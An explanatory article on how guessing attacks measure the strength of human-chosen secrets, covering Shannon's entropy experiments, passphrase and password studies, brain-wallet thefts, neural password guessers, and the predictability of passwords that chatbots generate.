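# Security mechanisms that relied on human language being hard to predict

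## How guessing is measured, and the three jobs given to human text

Several common security mechanisms depend on people's writing being hard for outsiders to predict, imitate or trace. A customer who opens an account with a memorable phrase relies on this, as does a website that makes visitors pass a reading test or an employee who criticises a company under an invented name. For most of the history of computing this was a safe assumption, because programs handled language badly. Language models have changed that. They are programs that assign a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so they can rank guesses at an unknown phrase and write fluent text.

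These mechanisms use human text for three jobs. The first is to serve as a secret, which proves identity because only its owner knows it. Passphrases (secrets made of several words) and answers to security questions work this way. The second is to show that a person is present, which requires text that programs cannot easily produce. Examples are written survey answers and responses to CAPTCHAs, automated tests meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. The third is to hide an author's identity, which works as long as readers cannot connect an unsigned text, or an account under a made-up name, with its author.

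A secret fails when somebody guesses it. A test of human presence fails once programs pass about as often as people do, even if no program could predict what a particular person would write. Anonymity fails when a reader can correctly guess which of a set of candidates wrote a text. The most developed measurements are those for passwords and other secrets, and they start from an experiment on printed English.

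### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, set out to measure how much information a letter of English carries. He had defined the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits, or bits, needed per letter under the most efficient possible coding. If all 26 letters were equally common and independent of one another, the entropy would be log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits per letter. Accounting for real letter frequencies lowers it to 4.14, the frequencies of letter pairs to 3.56, and those of triples to about 3.3. No tables existed for longer sequences, so Shannon used the statistics of English that every speaker knows but cannot state.

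In Shannon's experiment, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, with spaces counted as a 27th letter. After a wrong guess, the person learned the correct letter and moved on to the next. In one passage of 129 letters, the person guessed 89 correctly. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In a second version, the person kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Of 102 letters, 79 took one guess and eight took more than five.

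The numbers of attempts contain everything in the original passage. Shannon asked the reader to imagine an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order. Given only the list "1, 1, 1, 5, 1 …", the twin could rebuild the text by taking the first guess, the first, the first, the fifth and so on. The list is therefore an encoding of the passage, and because it consists mostly of ones it compresses well. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy F of the text lies between two limits:

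Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The right-hand side is the entropy of the list of attempts. The twin could recover the text from this list, so the text cannot contain more information than the list does. The left-hand side is the lowest entropy a text could have and still produce those shares under ideal guessing.

Shannon then took a hundred short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson and varied how much of the preceding text the guesser could see. With no context, the lower and upper limits were 3.19 and 4.03 bits per letter. With 14 letters of context they were 1.2 and 2.1, and with 100 letters they were 0.6 and 1.3. That last range is the famous result, which Shannon rounded to about one bit per letter. The samples were small, and the figures vary irregularly as the context grows. The proof of the lower limit assumes an ideal guesser, which no person is, but Shannon's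 rough calculations suggested that the limit held anyway. Newspaper prose, scientific writing and poetry were generally somewhat harder to guess than ordinary literary English.

### Language models as guessers

A language model can be tested with a version of the same game, with two changes. It predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary instead of a single best guess. The score for each step is the surprise at the token that actually came next, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. A token with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand scores about 10. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average of these scores. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a low perplexity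 marks a predictable text. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. On one large collection of text, a small model from 2021 had a perplexity of about 29 per token and a larger one from the same year about 12.

The two games are closely related but measure slightly different things. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that Shannon's player tries to name the right letter without estimating its probability, which is why the game gives limits on entropy rather than a direct estimate. The paper also warns that a system trained only to pick the best answer is not guaranteed to rank its second and third choices correctly, and that ranking matters a great deal for guessing secrets.

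Even quite old language models guess the next token better than people do. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of ordinary web text. The participants were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was right 56% of the time, and a model about a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, roughly five hours' work, stayed near the average. Part of the gap comes from the unfamiliar way models split words, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. Human perplexity is harder to measure because nobody can state 50,000 probabilities at each step. The researchers inferred it from people's judgements of which of two tokens was likelier, and the result reflects poor calibration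 as much as any weakness in English. By this estimate, people still did worse than GPT-2 small, a 2019 model.

Text becomes even more predictable with more context. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) ran four models with between one and eight billion parameters over web pages, encyclopedia articles, poems and other collections. With 100 characters of context, the average number of bits the models needed per character fell inside the range Shannon had found with human guessers. It kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off for web text. In long passages, a growing fraction of tokens became almost certain. Poems remained markedly harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia, and their curve seemed to flatten, though the researchers could not tell whether this was due to verse itself or to the models'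 training data.

Most secrets are at the other end of that curve. A password or passphrase is usually well under 100 characters long, the range in which the four models disagreed most and Shannon's guessers did worst. A missing name in the middle of a long document is much easier to guess because the guesser has thousands of characters on either side. An attack also differs from Shannon's game because his player learned the right letter after every step, while someone guessing a passphrase learns nothing until the whole phrase is right. The probabilities of the words therefore multiply, so if a model gives each of four words a one-in-ten chance, the phrase has a one-in-ten-thousand chance. A program that attacks secrets this way lists whole candidates in order of total probability. The real secret's position in that list is its guess rank, the number of guesses the method needs to reach it.

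### Online, offline and targeted guessing

Whether a given guess rank is safe depends on how many guesses the attacker gets. In online guessing, the attacker tries secrets against a live service, which can count failures and stop accepting attempts. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows at most 100 consecutive failures on an account before the service must disable the password. Many services have set much lower limits, and some none.

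In offline guessing, the attacker has stolen the file against which the service checks logins. A careful service stores hashes, the scrambled output of a one-way calculation, instead of the passwords themselves. It includes a random value called a salt in each calculation so that two users with the same password have different entries. The attacker hashes each candidate and looks for a match, and the service cannot limit the number of guesses. Attackers can compute many billions of hashes a second, according to NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, an appendix to the same guidelines. At ten billion a second, an attacker can try nearly 2⁵⁰ candidates in a day, while the online limit of 100 attempts is less than 2⁷. Deliberately slow hashing reduces the number of offline guesses but still allows more than the online limit.

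Guessing attacks also differ in whose accounts the attacker wants. In targeted guessing, the attacker wants one particular person's account and can research that person first. In what security researchers call trawling, the attacker tries the most common secrets across many accounts to get into any of them. Trawling usually goes with online guessing, because a limit on attempts per account doesn't limit how many accounts an attacker can try. If one user in a hundred has the same password, a single guess at each of a million accounts opens ten thousand of them, and no account records more than one failure.

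### Why average entropy misleads

Entropy came into password policy partly through the research on English. NIST's mid-2000s guideline treated a user-chosen password as something like English text. It gave the first character 4 bits and each of the next seven 2 bits, according to Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005), so an eight-character password had 18 bits. If the password were a random secret with 18 bits of entropy, ten guesses at each account would open about one account in 26,000.

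The trouble is that entropy is an average over all the secrets people choose, and attackers do not have to go after the average one. Take a question to which half of all users give the same answer, while the other half spread evenly over 2²⁰ (about a million) other answers. The common answer has probability 1/2 and each of the rest has probability 1/2²¹. Shannon entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, comes to

½ × 1 + ½ × 21 = 11 bits.

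A secret chosen at random from 2,048 equally likely values has eleven bits of entropy, and one guess would open one account in 2,048, compared with half of the accounts here.

Bonneau (2012), in *Guessing human-chosen secrets*, a doctoral dissertation at Cambridge, worked out a measure that follows what the attacker actually gains. Suppose that an attacker makes β guesses per account and opens a share λ of the accounts. Against a secret drawn at random from N equally likely values, β guesses would open a share β/N. Setting the two shares equal gives N = β/λ, so the human-chosen secret is worth as much as a random one of length

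effective bits = log₂ (β / λ).

For the question above, with one guess and half the accounts open, this is log₂ (1 / 0.5), or 1 bit. Opening three quarters of the accounts takes 2¹⁹ + 1 guesses on each, which gives the same distribution a strength of about 19.4 bits. The strength depends on the attacker's aim, so neither figure is the "real" one. Serdar Boztaş had already defined the share of accounts that a fixed number of guesses opens, and John Pliam the number of guesses needed to reach a chosen share. Bonneau expressed both in bits and added a third measure, which accounts for the attacker stopping work on an account once it opens. He also extended Boztaş's and Pliam's results to prove that the gap between Shannon entropy and these measures can be arbitrarily large.

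The average number of guesses is also a poor measure of password strength. Bonneau's example is the file of 32 million passwords that leaked from the gaming website RockYou in 2009. At least twenty users appear to have had random 32-character passwords. Those accounts alone push the average above 2¹⁰⁶ guesses, which would make everyone else's passwords look perfectly safe.

This also happens in less extreme cases. The dissertation compares 204,508 four-digit codes that people used to unlock an iPhone application with about 1.8 million four-digit strings found inside the RockYou passwords. The last column below gives the formula's result for three guesses.

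| Four-digit codes | Shannon entropy (bits) | Share opened by three guesses | Effective bits at three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 13.29 | 0.03% | 13.3 |
| Phone unlock codes | 11.42 | 9.23% | 5.0 |
| Strings inside RockYou passwords | 10.74 | 8.04% | 5.2 |

Measured by entropy, both sets of human-chosen codes look only slightly worse than random codes. Entropy also ranks the two sets in the wrong order for an attacker with three tries, because the phone codes have higher entropy but are easier to guess.

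The best-known figures for whole passwords come from Bonneau's *The science of guessing*, a companion paper of the same year that drew on the logins of 69 million Yahoo users over 48 hours in May 2011. A server hashed each password with a secret key, which the researchers destroyed before the analysis, so they could count how often each password occurred without learning what any of them was. The most common password belonged to 1.08% of users. The passwords provided fewer than 10 bits of security against online guessing across many accounts and only about 20 against a well-informed offline attack. Even a sample this large could not establish the passwords' entropy, because 42.5% of the logins used a password that appeared only once, and a larger sample would have kept turning up new ones and raising the estimate. NIST has since stopped using entropy to judge passwords that users choose,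 citing the difficulty of estimating it, and relies mainly on length.

Effective bits need not add up when a scheme asks for two secrets or strings several words together. In the example with the popular answer, ten guesses correspond to about 4.3 effective bits. If a service asks two such questions and users answer them independently, ten guesses at the pair still open a quarter of the accounts. That is 5.3 bits, rather than the 8.6 that addition would give. One person's answers are often related, which weakens the pair further.

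All of these figures assume an attacker who knows exactly how popular every secret is and guesses in the best possible order. Real attackers have to approximate that order. A better language model brings them closer to it but cannot improve on it. Where human choices are spread out, even the best order takes many guesses, and prediction doesn't help against a secret that a machine has drawn at random.

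### Three ways a defence can weaken

The simplest way to weaken a text-based defence is to make its text easier to predict. When somebody builds a program that puts likely phrases nearer the top of its list of guesses, a secret's guess rank falls even though the secret hasn't changed. Better prediction also affects the other two jobs of text, because a program that predicts what people write can also write like them, and one that has learned an author's habits can recognise that author's unsigned work. For secrets, the remedies are to generate them at random and to refuse the most common choices with a blocklist. NIST now requires such a blocklist for services that let users pick their own passwords.

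A defence can also fail because the facts leak. If a mother's maiden name is in a public register, or an old password is in a breached file, the attacker can look it up instead of predicting it, and its guess rank drops to one. Even an answer that only one user in a million would give offers no protection once somebody has published it, and a blocklist of popular answers would not catch it. This is the main reason to treat targeted guessing separately, since a figure for a whole population leaves out whatever an attacker can find out about one person.

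Finally, the work can become cheaper. Faster hardware lets an attacker test more candidates for the same money even if the order of guesses has not improved, so NIST tells services to increase the computation their hashing requires as computers get faster. Labour can become cheaper too. A patient investigator could always have read through years of posts to work out who was behind an account, and an organised fraud could always have paid people to solve puzzles or fill in questionnaires. The expense protected most users, and a program that reads and writes well enough removes much of it.

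An experiment does not always make clear which of the three is at work. When a language model names someone's home town from a few posts, it may have inferred the town from the way the person writes, or its training text may have included a page that gave it. If the model inferred the town, the person's writing revealed more than anyone thought and writing differently might have helped, but no change of style would have hidden a fact that was already published.

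## Passphrases that people choose for themselves

The usual argument for passphrases is that four words from a vocabulary of 20,000 can be combined in 1.6 × 10¹⁷ ways, or about 2⁵⁷, and are easier to remember than a jumble of letters and symbols. People therefore use passphrases to protect important things such as password managers, encryption keys and cryptocurrency wallets, where the phrases often have to survive offline guessing.

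The arithmetic is correct only if people choose words at random. For a long time researchers could not check whether they do, because there was no public collection of phrases that people had actually used.

### The Amazon PayPhrase study

Bonneau and the linguist Ekaterina Shutova got around the problem in *Linguistic Properties of Multi-word Passphrases* (2012) by testing more than 100,000 phrases on the registration page of PayPhrase, a service Amazon was then running. PayPhrase let US customers register a phrase of at least two words, and no two customers could have the same one. The page gave one error message for a phrase that another customer already had and a different one for a banned or invalid phrase, so Bonneau and Shutova could tell whether anybody had chosen the phrase they submitted.

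One part of the test used a list of 20,656 phrases, mainly film titles, sports teams and other proper names from Wikipedia, along with idioms and slang. Customers had already registered about 8,000 of them. Bonneau wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, that many customers had ignored the standard advice to pick nonsense and had chosen phrases like "Harry Potter".

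Turning that count into a share of customers takes some care. An unavailable phrase shows that at least one person wanted it, but anyone who wanted it later had to pick something else. If each of N customers would choose a phrase with probability p, the chance that at least one of them has claimed it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. So the fraction of a list that is already gone, together with an estimate of N, gives an estimate of how popular its phrases are. Bonneau and Shutova put the share of users that their list covered at about 1.13%. In effective bits, that is

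log₂ (20,656 / 0.0113) ≈ 20.8 bits.

In a set of leaked passwords, the two most popular covered a similar share of accounts, which works out at 7.5 bits. An attacker who wants to break into the easiest one per cent of accounts therefore needs about ten thousand times as many guesses per account against phrases as against passwords. Bonneau considered this a real improvement, but not enough to stop online guessing without a proper limit on attempts. It does not stop offline guessing, because a computer can try 20,656 candidates in an instant.

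The total number of customers was a rough estimate, but if the true number were half as large, the same list would cover twice the share and the strength would fall by only one bit. A more serious limit is that most of the phrases had only two words, so the study could not directly show how people choose longer ones. The figure also describes the least careful customers, and those who picked something obscure may have chosen much stronger phrases.

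### How people pick the words

Bonneau and Shutova then tested ordinary phrases generated from two large collections of English text according to how often each phrase occurs. Customers strongly preferred a noun with one modifier, such as "operation room", or a verb with one modifier, such as "send immediately". They were less keen on a verb followed by its object, which is closer to a full sentence.

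Within each type, customers were more likely to register phrases that are common in ordinary usage. For example, they were more likely to choose "young man" than "young table". But the most common English phrases made up a smaller share of registered phrases than of phrases in text, which suggests that some customers had tried to be random.

Bonneau and Shutova used Google's counts of word sequences to work out how safe phrases of up to five words would be if people chose each one as often as it occurs in English. Even at five words, fewer than 30 bits of guessing work would open more than half of the accounts, and each additional word added less security than the one before. Thirty bits is about a billion guesses, which would take a tenth of a second at the ten billion hashes a second used earlier as an example. With a hash so slow that the attacker managed only ten thousand a second, the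 same guesses would take about 30 hours.

Bonneau presented this as a worst case. It assumes that users make no effort to be random and that the attacker knows the exact frequency of every phrase.

### Phrases from leaked files

In *MASCARA*, Mukherjee, Murali and colleagues (2023) found longer phrases in leaked passwords. They started with about 1.4 billion pairs of email addresses and passwords and kept the 5.7 million different passwords with at least 20 characters. Removing strings that looked like hashes or email addresses, or that had too few letters, left 1.8 million. A program then tried to split each one into words and accepted it if it contained at least three English words of three or more letters. This produced 72,999 different phrases. The three most popular included the names of a rock band and a cartoon character.

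The researchers read 100 of the strings the program had rejected and judged that 18 could be passphrases. If that sample is typical, the program missed roughly 300,000 phrases, about four times as many as it found. The missed phrases are probably the ones their owners had altered most, so the collection leans towards plain English.

The researchers used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 3,000 of the phrases. The scores were close to those of ordinary text. Phrases made of randomly drawn words scored far higher.

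The researchers estimated guess ranks with simpler programs that predict the next word or character from the few before it, trained on about 70,000 of the phrases. They could do this without running the guesses, because each program can produce random phrases along with the probability of each. In a sample of n phrases, one with probability p represents roughly 1/(np) phrases of similar likelihood. Adding up 1/(np) for every sampled phrase more probable than a given phrase gives that phrase's approximate rank. The researchers kept the lowest rank that any of the programs gave.

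By this estimate, half of the human-chosen phrases could be guessed within 10¹⁴ attempts, which would take under three hours at ten billion a second. Half of the randomly drawn phrases would take at least 10⁴⁰ attempts. The gap is partly due to length, because 10⁴⁰ corresponds to about ten random words, while most of the human-chosen phrases had seven words or fewer.

10¹⁴ guesses is equivalent to nearly 47 bits, well above Bonneau and Shutova's 30. The two estimates are compatible because real people choose more randomly than the worst case assumes, and because the programs in the leak study had only 70,000 examples to learn from, whereas the ideal attacker knows how likely each passphrase is. A better guessing program could only lower the 47-bit estimate.

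People told to use random words do not choose them at random. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends passwords made of three random words. Hachem, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Password Cracking for Digital Investigations*, asked 231 people to make up three-word passwords. An attack using a word list of the most common 30% of English words cracked up to 77.5% of them. The participants may have taken less care than usual because the passwords were only for a survey.

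### Longer phrases and better guessers

Nobody appears to have published a test of a current language model against long phrases that people chose for themselves, so the evidence on how much such a model would improve guessing is indirect.

*Long Passphrases* (Bonk, Parish and colleagues, 2021) describes a study that asked 40 people to create phrases of at least seven words, including a proper noun, and encouraged them to base the phrase on a short story and to use slang. In 59% of the phrases, every word appeared on a list of about 490,000 common English words. That alone is little help to an attacker, because the list allows about 2¹³² seven-word combinations. The researchers could not build any of the phrases by chaining together overlapping word sequences from a 450-million-word collection of American English.

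This is encouraging, but the test was narrow. An exact match fails if one link in the chain is missing from the collection, whereas a language model gives some probability to every possible next word and can reach phrases that nobody has written before. Bonk and colleagues warned against treating the phrases as safe from better language modelling. With only 39 phrases, a result of zero would also not be surprising if the true rate were several per cent. Two of the phrases turned up word for word in a Google search, and three contained references to the university where the study took place, such as professors' names, which someone who knew the participants could have guessed at.

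Research on ordinary passwords gives mixed hints about how well language models would guess passphrases. *PassGPT+* (2026) showed that a password guesser does better if it starts from a model that has already learned ordinary language, and *MAYA* (2025) showed that only guessers that build a password piece by piece stay effective as passwords get longer. But in *When Intelligence Fails* (2025), small general models with no special training on passwords guessed fewer than 1.5% of them in ten tries. Passphrases resemble language models' training text more than passwords do, so a model's knowledge of English should help more with them, though how much more is unknown.

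### Brain wallets

Attackers were able to profit from chosen phrases without a language model. A brain wallet is a Bitcoin account whose secret key comes from a password or phrase that the owner memorises. In the simplest version, software runs the phrase once through a fast hash to produce the key. The hash has no salt and Bitcoin's payment ledger is public, so an attacker can check each guess against every account at once, as often as hardware allows. The ledger also shows when money enters and leaves each account, which makes it an unusually good record of real guessing attacks.

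Vasek, Bonneau and colleagues (2017), in *The Bitcoin Brain Drain*, tried about 300 billion candidate passwords. They identified 884 brain wallets in use between September 2011 and August 2015, together worth around $100,000. All but 21 were emptied, usually within 24 hours and often within minutes, as about a dozen "drainers" competed to reach the money first.

In the dissertation *Measuring Bitcoin-based Cybercrime*, Vasek (2017) extended the search to 3.9 trillion candidates and to payments up to February 2017. This brought the total to 1,730 wallets, which had received about $261,000. Half had lost their money within 32 minutes. Some withdrawals were not thefts. One of the researchers made the largest by accident, and the wallet's owner made the second largest. Wallets found with lists of phrases, such as song lyrics and quotations, survived longer than those found with lists of old passwords,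 but most wallets in both groups were empty within a day.

Vasek found no sign that people chose stronger secrets when they had more money to protect. But the strength measure was designed for passwords and overrated some weak phrases, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

These losses do not show how often brain wallets fail. A wallet whose phrase nobody has guessed looks like any other Bitcoin account, so the researchers could count only the wallets whose phrases they had guessed. Testing thirteen times as many candidate phrases against eighteen more months of payments roughly doubled the number of wallets they knew about, and there were probably more to find. Some newer tools derive the key with a deliberately slow function, so each guess takes much longer. Vasek did not search for wallets made with those tools.

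### Words drawn at random

Bonneau concluded from the PayPhrase work that only randomly generated phrases could be trusted to resist offline guessing. The best-known way to make one is Diceware, which Arnold Reinhold published in 1995. For each word, the user rolls five dice and looks up the result in a numbered list. Five dice can land in 6⁵ = 7,776 ways, so the list has 7,776 words, and each word contributes log₂ 7,776, or about 12.92 bits (*Qatsi*, 2025). Because the rolls are independent, these add up to 51.7 bits for four words and 77.5 for six.

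| Random words | Possible phrases | Bits | Time to try all at ten billion a second | Time to try all at ten thousand a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 51.7 | 4 days | 12,000 years |
| Five | 2.8 × 10¹⁹ | 64.6 | 90 years | 90 million years |
| Six | 2.2 × 10²³ | 77.5 | 700,000 years | 700 billion years |

On average, an attacker finds the phrase after trying half of the possible phrases. Four words are ample for an online account or a file with slow hashing, but a stolen file with fast hashing requires six.

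No language model can improve on these figures. If N phrases are equally likely, an attacker who makes g different guesses, in any order, has a g/N chance of finding the right one. A language model would try sensible phrases first and leave "clay reactive smasher authentic chrome hamster", an example from Mukherjee and colleagues, until very late. That order gains nothing, because dice are equally likely to produce any phrase. The figures in the table are already calculated for an attacker who knows the word list and the number of words.

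The guarantee weakens if users keep rolling until they get a phrase they like, because an attacker can then try to predict their taste. A user can choose a given phrase from k draws only if it was among them, and the chance of that is at most k/N, where N is the number of possible phrases. Picking the favourite of three phrases therefore reduces the entropy by at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

Random choice also works with words that form a sentence. In *LLM-Generated Passphrases That Are Secure and Easy to Remember*, Li, Geiping and colleagues (2025) had language models write short phrases by drawing each token at random from the model's own probabilities. A phrase with probability P has a strength of −log₂ P bits. The researchers kept only phrases of at most eight words and at least 47 bits. An attacker with the same model and prompt can calculate every probability but cannot know which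 phrase was drawn, so any single guess has at most about a one in 2⁴⁷ chance of being right. Discarding unsuitable phrases makes the remaining ones more likely, so the researchers subtracted log₂ n bits when an acceptable phrase took n attempts. A 47-bit phrase is weaker than four Diceware words, though some of the models' phrases reached 80 bits.

### The cost in memory

People often forget random words. In a study by Richard Shay and colleagues (2012), which Bonk and colleagues summarise, 72% of participants stored their assigned password or passphrase. Of those who did not, 48.5% could recall it two to five days later. The passphrases did no better than random passwords of similar strength. In *Understanding Password Preferences, Memorability, and Security through a Human-Centered Lens* (2026), participants remembered 75 of 79 passwords they had made up and one of five from a random generator,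 but five is too few to say much about random passwords.

Mukherjee and colleagues wanted a compromise between the two extremes. Their program, which shares the paper's name, builds phrases from word pairs found in Wikipedia. It leaves out the most predictable pairs and favours common words and words of similar length, which earlier typing experiments had linked to fewer errors. One phrase it produced was "edge bands influenced how far north south". In their test, the researchers had 301 people each pick one of three phrases from the same generator and practise it five times, then invited them back two days later.

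Across all lengths, 26% of those who returned could type a MASCARA phrase correctly and 24% a Diceware phrase. For phrases of seven words or fewer, which over 90% of returning participants said they preferred, the figures were 46% for MASCARA and 23% for Diceware. The groups were small, and only 50 people with a Diceware phrase of any length returned. The Diceware result may also be too high, because only 61% of that group returned, compared with 85% for MASCARA, and people who did not return had done worse on the first day.

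The gain in memorability came with a large loss of strength. The researchers estimated that the MASCARA phrases in the memory test had a median guess rank of about 10¹⁴, roughly the same as that of the phrases people chose for themselves in the leaked files.

Letting people choose from randomly selected words seems to be a better compromise. Nikola Blanchard and colleagues (2018) showed each participant a set of random words and asked them to build a phrase from it. According to Bonk and colleagues, recall rose from 23% with a fully random phrase to 40% with a set of 20 words and 51% with a set of 100, while the phrases kept 97–99% of the maximum entropy. These entropy figures are averages, so the most predictable choices may have lost more.

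Phrases that people compose themselves are easier to remember, but they still take effort. In Bonk and colleagues' study, 77% of login attempts succeeded a month after the previous session, even though the system allowed about one wrong character in eight. Those who struggled most included participants whose phrases had no grammatical structure and some who had chosen sentences made of common words but mixed up the order.

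Regular practice makes random codes considerably easier to remember. Bonneau and Stuart Schechter (2014) taught people a random 56-bit code, slightly stronger than four Diceware words, by starting with a short piece and adding to it over two weeks of logins. After three days without using it, 88% could recall the whole code, and after a two-week break 59% could.

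## Passwords, learned guessers and machine-made passwords

Researchers can measure far more precisely how much a language model helps in guessing passwords than in guessing passphrases, because thieves have published so many real passwords. Most tests use the same stolen file.

### RockYou and the held-out test

The RockYou file, leaked in 2009, contains 32 million passwords, of which 14.3 million are distinct. It is unusually useful because the company had stored the passwords in plain text. When hashed passwords leak, the public sees only those that someone has cracked, so the strongest are missing.

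Effective bits are hard to calculate from such a file, because even very large samples, such as Bonneau's Yahoo logins, do not show how popular the rarer passwords are. Researchers therefore use a held-out test. They split a leak at random, let a guesser learn from the larger part and have it produce a fixed number of guesses. If G is the set of guesses and T the set of passwords held back, the match rate is

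|G ∩ T| / |T|,

the share of held-back passwords that appear among the guesses. The researchers make sure that the two parts have no password in common, so a program that had only memorised its training file would score zero.

Studies of password guessing report the match rate at several numbers of guesses to represent different attackers. Ten thousand guesses are far more than a well-secured login page allows. An attacker who can compute ten billion hashes a second can try a hundred million guesses in a hundredth of a second, while one limited to ten thousand hashes a second needs nearly three hours.

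A match rate differs from the share of accounts that an attacker would open because the held-back set contains each password once, however many people chose it. The size of the set also limits the rate. Against 2.4 million held-back passwords, even a perfect guesser could match only 0.4% in ten thousand guesses.

### A guesser that starts from ordinary text

*PassGPT+* tests whether knowing ordinary language helps a program guess passwords. The researchers started with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on about 40 gigabytes of web text. They trained it further on 9.5 million RockYou passwords and tested it on 2.4 million others. They compared it with PassGPT, a 2023 program of the same type trained only on passwords, and with Hashcat, a widely used tool that applies hand-written rules, such as swapping letters for similar-looking digits, to a list of words.

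| Guesses | Hashcat (rules) | PassGPT (passwords only) | PassGPT+ (ordinary text, then passwords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.0095% | 0.010% | 0.0093% |
| 10⁵ | 0.092% | 0.050% | 0.085% |
| 10⁶ | 0.69% | 0.50% | 0.78% |
| 10⁷ | 4.65% | 4.25% | 5.66% |
| 10⁸ | not reported | 19.37% | 22.53% |

At 100,000 guesses the rules were slightly ahead, probably because people's most obvious habits are easy to write as rules. PassGPT+ led from a million guesses onwards. Its advantage over PassGPT shrank as the list grew, from 56% more matches at a million guesses to 33% at ten million and 16% at a hundred million. The share of guesses that matched a held-back password also fell, from about one in 74 over the first ten million to one in 186 over the whole hundred million.

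Some of the gain may come from changes unrelated to language. PassGPT+ has 12 layers where PassGPT has eight, and it went through the training passwords three times instead of once. The researchers did not test these changes separately. They also ran each test only once and took some of the scores for competing methods from earlier papers.

They then tested PassGPT+ on passwords from a 2020 leak, excluding any that also appeared in RockYou. With no further training, it matched 17.72% of them in a hundred million guesses, 79% of its RockYou score. People's password habits had evidently not changed much in eleven years. They may not have changed much since. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *The world's most popular passwords for 2026 have been revealed* that a variant of "123456" was still the world's most popular password.

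Both tests left out passwords of more than ten characters, which make up about 9% of RockYou's passwords but 28% of those leaked from LinkedIn in 2012. The results are therefore weak evidence about people who choose long passwords.

### Knowing language and knowing habits

*When Intelligence Fails* describes the opposite case, in which the guesser is a model trained on general language but not specifically on passwords. The researchers invented 20,000 user profiles with names, birth dates, hobbies and favourite words, and had three general models make ten guesses at each person's password. The best model, TinyLlama, guessed 1.34% of the passwords when the researchers ignored capital letters and punctuation, and none of the three guessed any password exactly. The paper reports 31% for an older statistical method that learns common password structures.

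The comparison is probably unfair to current models. The three in the test had roughly a billion parameters or fewer, which is tiny by 2026 standards. A program also invented the user profiles, and if it built the passwords from simple recipes, that would favor a rule-based guesser. Some of the scores also differ between the paper's text and its tables. Larger models do seem to benefit from personal details. In *Password Strength Analysis Through Social Network Data Exposure* (2025), most of the chat models judged password strength better when they had more information about the user, and Claude had the best average accuracy, at 75%. But judging a password's strength is much easier than guessing the password, because the model can see what it is judging.

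*MAYA* compares six guessers trained on real passwords, all rebuilt to a common standard. It tests them on eight password leaks from 2009 to 2016, with up to 500 million guesses and passwords of up to 12 characters. FLA, the oldest of the six, did best. It dates from 2016 and uses an earlier kind of neural network than PassGPT, which has the same type as GPT-2. On average, FLA guessed 49% of the passwords held back from training, compared with 37% for PassGPT. Part of the gap may come from repetition, since more than a quarter of PassGPT's guesses were duplicates and FLA produces none. Nobody appears to have tested FLA against the 2026 program PassGPT+ on the same passwords, so PassGPT+ may not be the best guesser available.

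The choice of training passwords mattered at least as much as the type of network. When FLA was trained on RockYou passwords, it matched 60% of held-back RockYou passwords, 30% of those from the Russian email service Mail.ru and 19% of those from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. When it was trained on Taobao passwords, it matched 46% of them. Many Chinese users choose strings of digits that sound like words, and a program trained on American passwords is unlikely to try those.

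Passwords therefore seem to depend more on habit than on language. A general model has seen the word "monkey" in its training data, but it needs examples of passwords to learn that people are much more likely to add "123" to it than "847". Once a guesser has learned those habits, training on ordinary language may help it with words that were rare or missing in its password data. *KAPG* (2025) found that guessers trained only on leaks miss passwords that refer to things in the outside world, but that simply adding outside knowledge lowered their overall accuracy because it diluted what they had learned from real passwords.

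Neither kind of knowledge helps much with random strings. *DECKER* (2026), a study of programs that recognise keystrokes, used a language model to correct their mistakes. This raised the rate of exact recovery by 8 to 12 percentage points for human-style passwords, but by no more than two or three for random ones.

The *MAYA* results also show that length and a mix of character types protect human-chosen passwords much better than rarity does. FLA matched 73% of passwords with four to seven characters, 36% of those with eight to ten and 12% of those with 11 or 12. It matched 54% of passwords that used a single type of character, such as lower-case letters, and 14% of those that mixed letters, digits and symbols. It still matched 47% of the least common 90% of passwords, apparently because many of them are slight variations on popular ones.

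### Passwords that language models write

Some people now ask a chatbot for a password, and the result usually looks much stronger than one they would have made up. In February 2026, the AI security company Irregular tested the strength of such passwords for *Vibe Password Generation*. Its researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. They got 30 different passwords, one of which came up 18 times.

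That password had 16 characters and a mixture of letters, digits and symbols. Programs that estimate password strength rated passwords of this kind at around 100 bits, or said that they would take centuries to crack. These programs look at the string itself and cannot tell how likely its author was to produce it. An attacker who knew which model the user had asked, and how, could have opened 36% of such accounts with one guess. In effective bits, that is

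log₂ (1 / 0.36) ≈ 1.5.

Fifty runs are too few to estimate the percentage precisely. The researchers also accessed the model through a developer service that omits the consumer app's standard instructions, so the app's answers could differ.

Irregular estimated the passwords' average entropy by counting how often each character appeared at each position, applying Shannon's entropy formula and adding up the results. The total was about 27 bits, compared with about 98 for a random 16-character password. The method treats the positions as independent, which overstates the passwords' strength, although the small sample has the opposite effect.

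OpenAI's API for GPT-5.2 reveals some of the model's probabilities, so the researchers could directly measure how predictable its passwords were. One 20-character password had about 20 bits of entropy, or roughly one bit per character, which is the figure Shannon gave for English prose. A random password of that length would have more than 120 bits. The model assigned one of the digits a probability of 99.7%.

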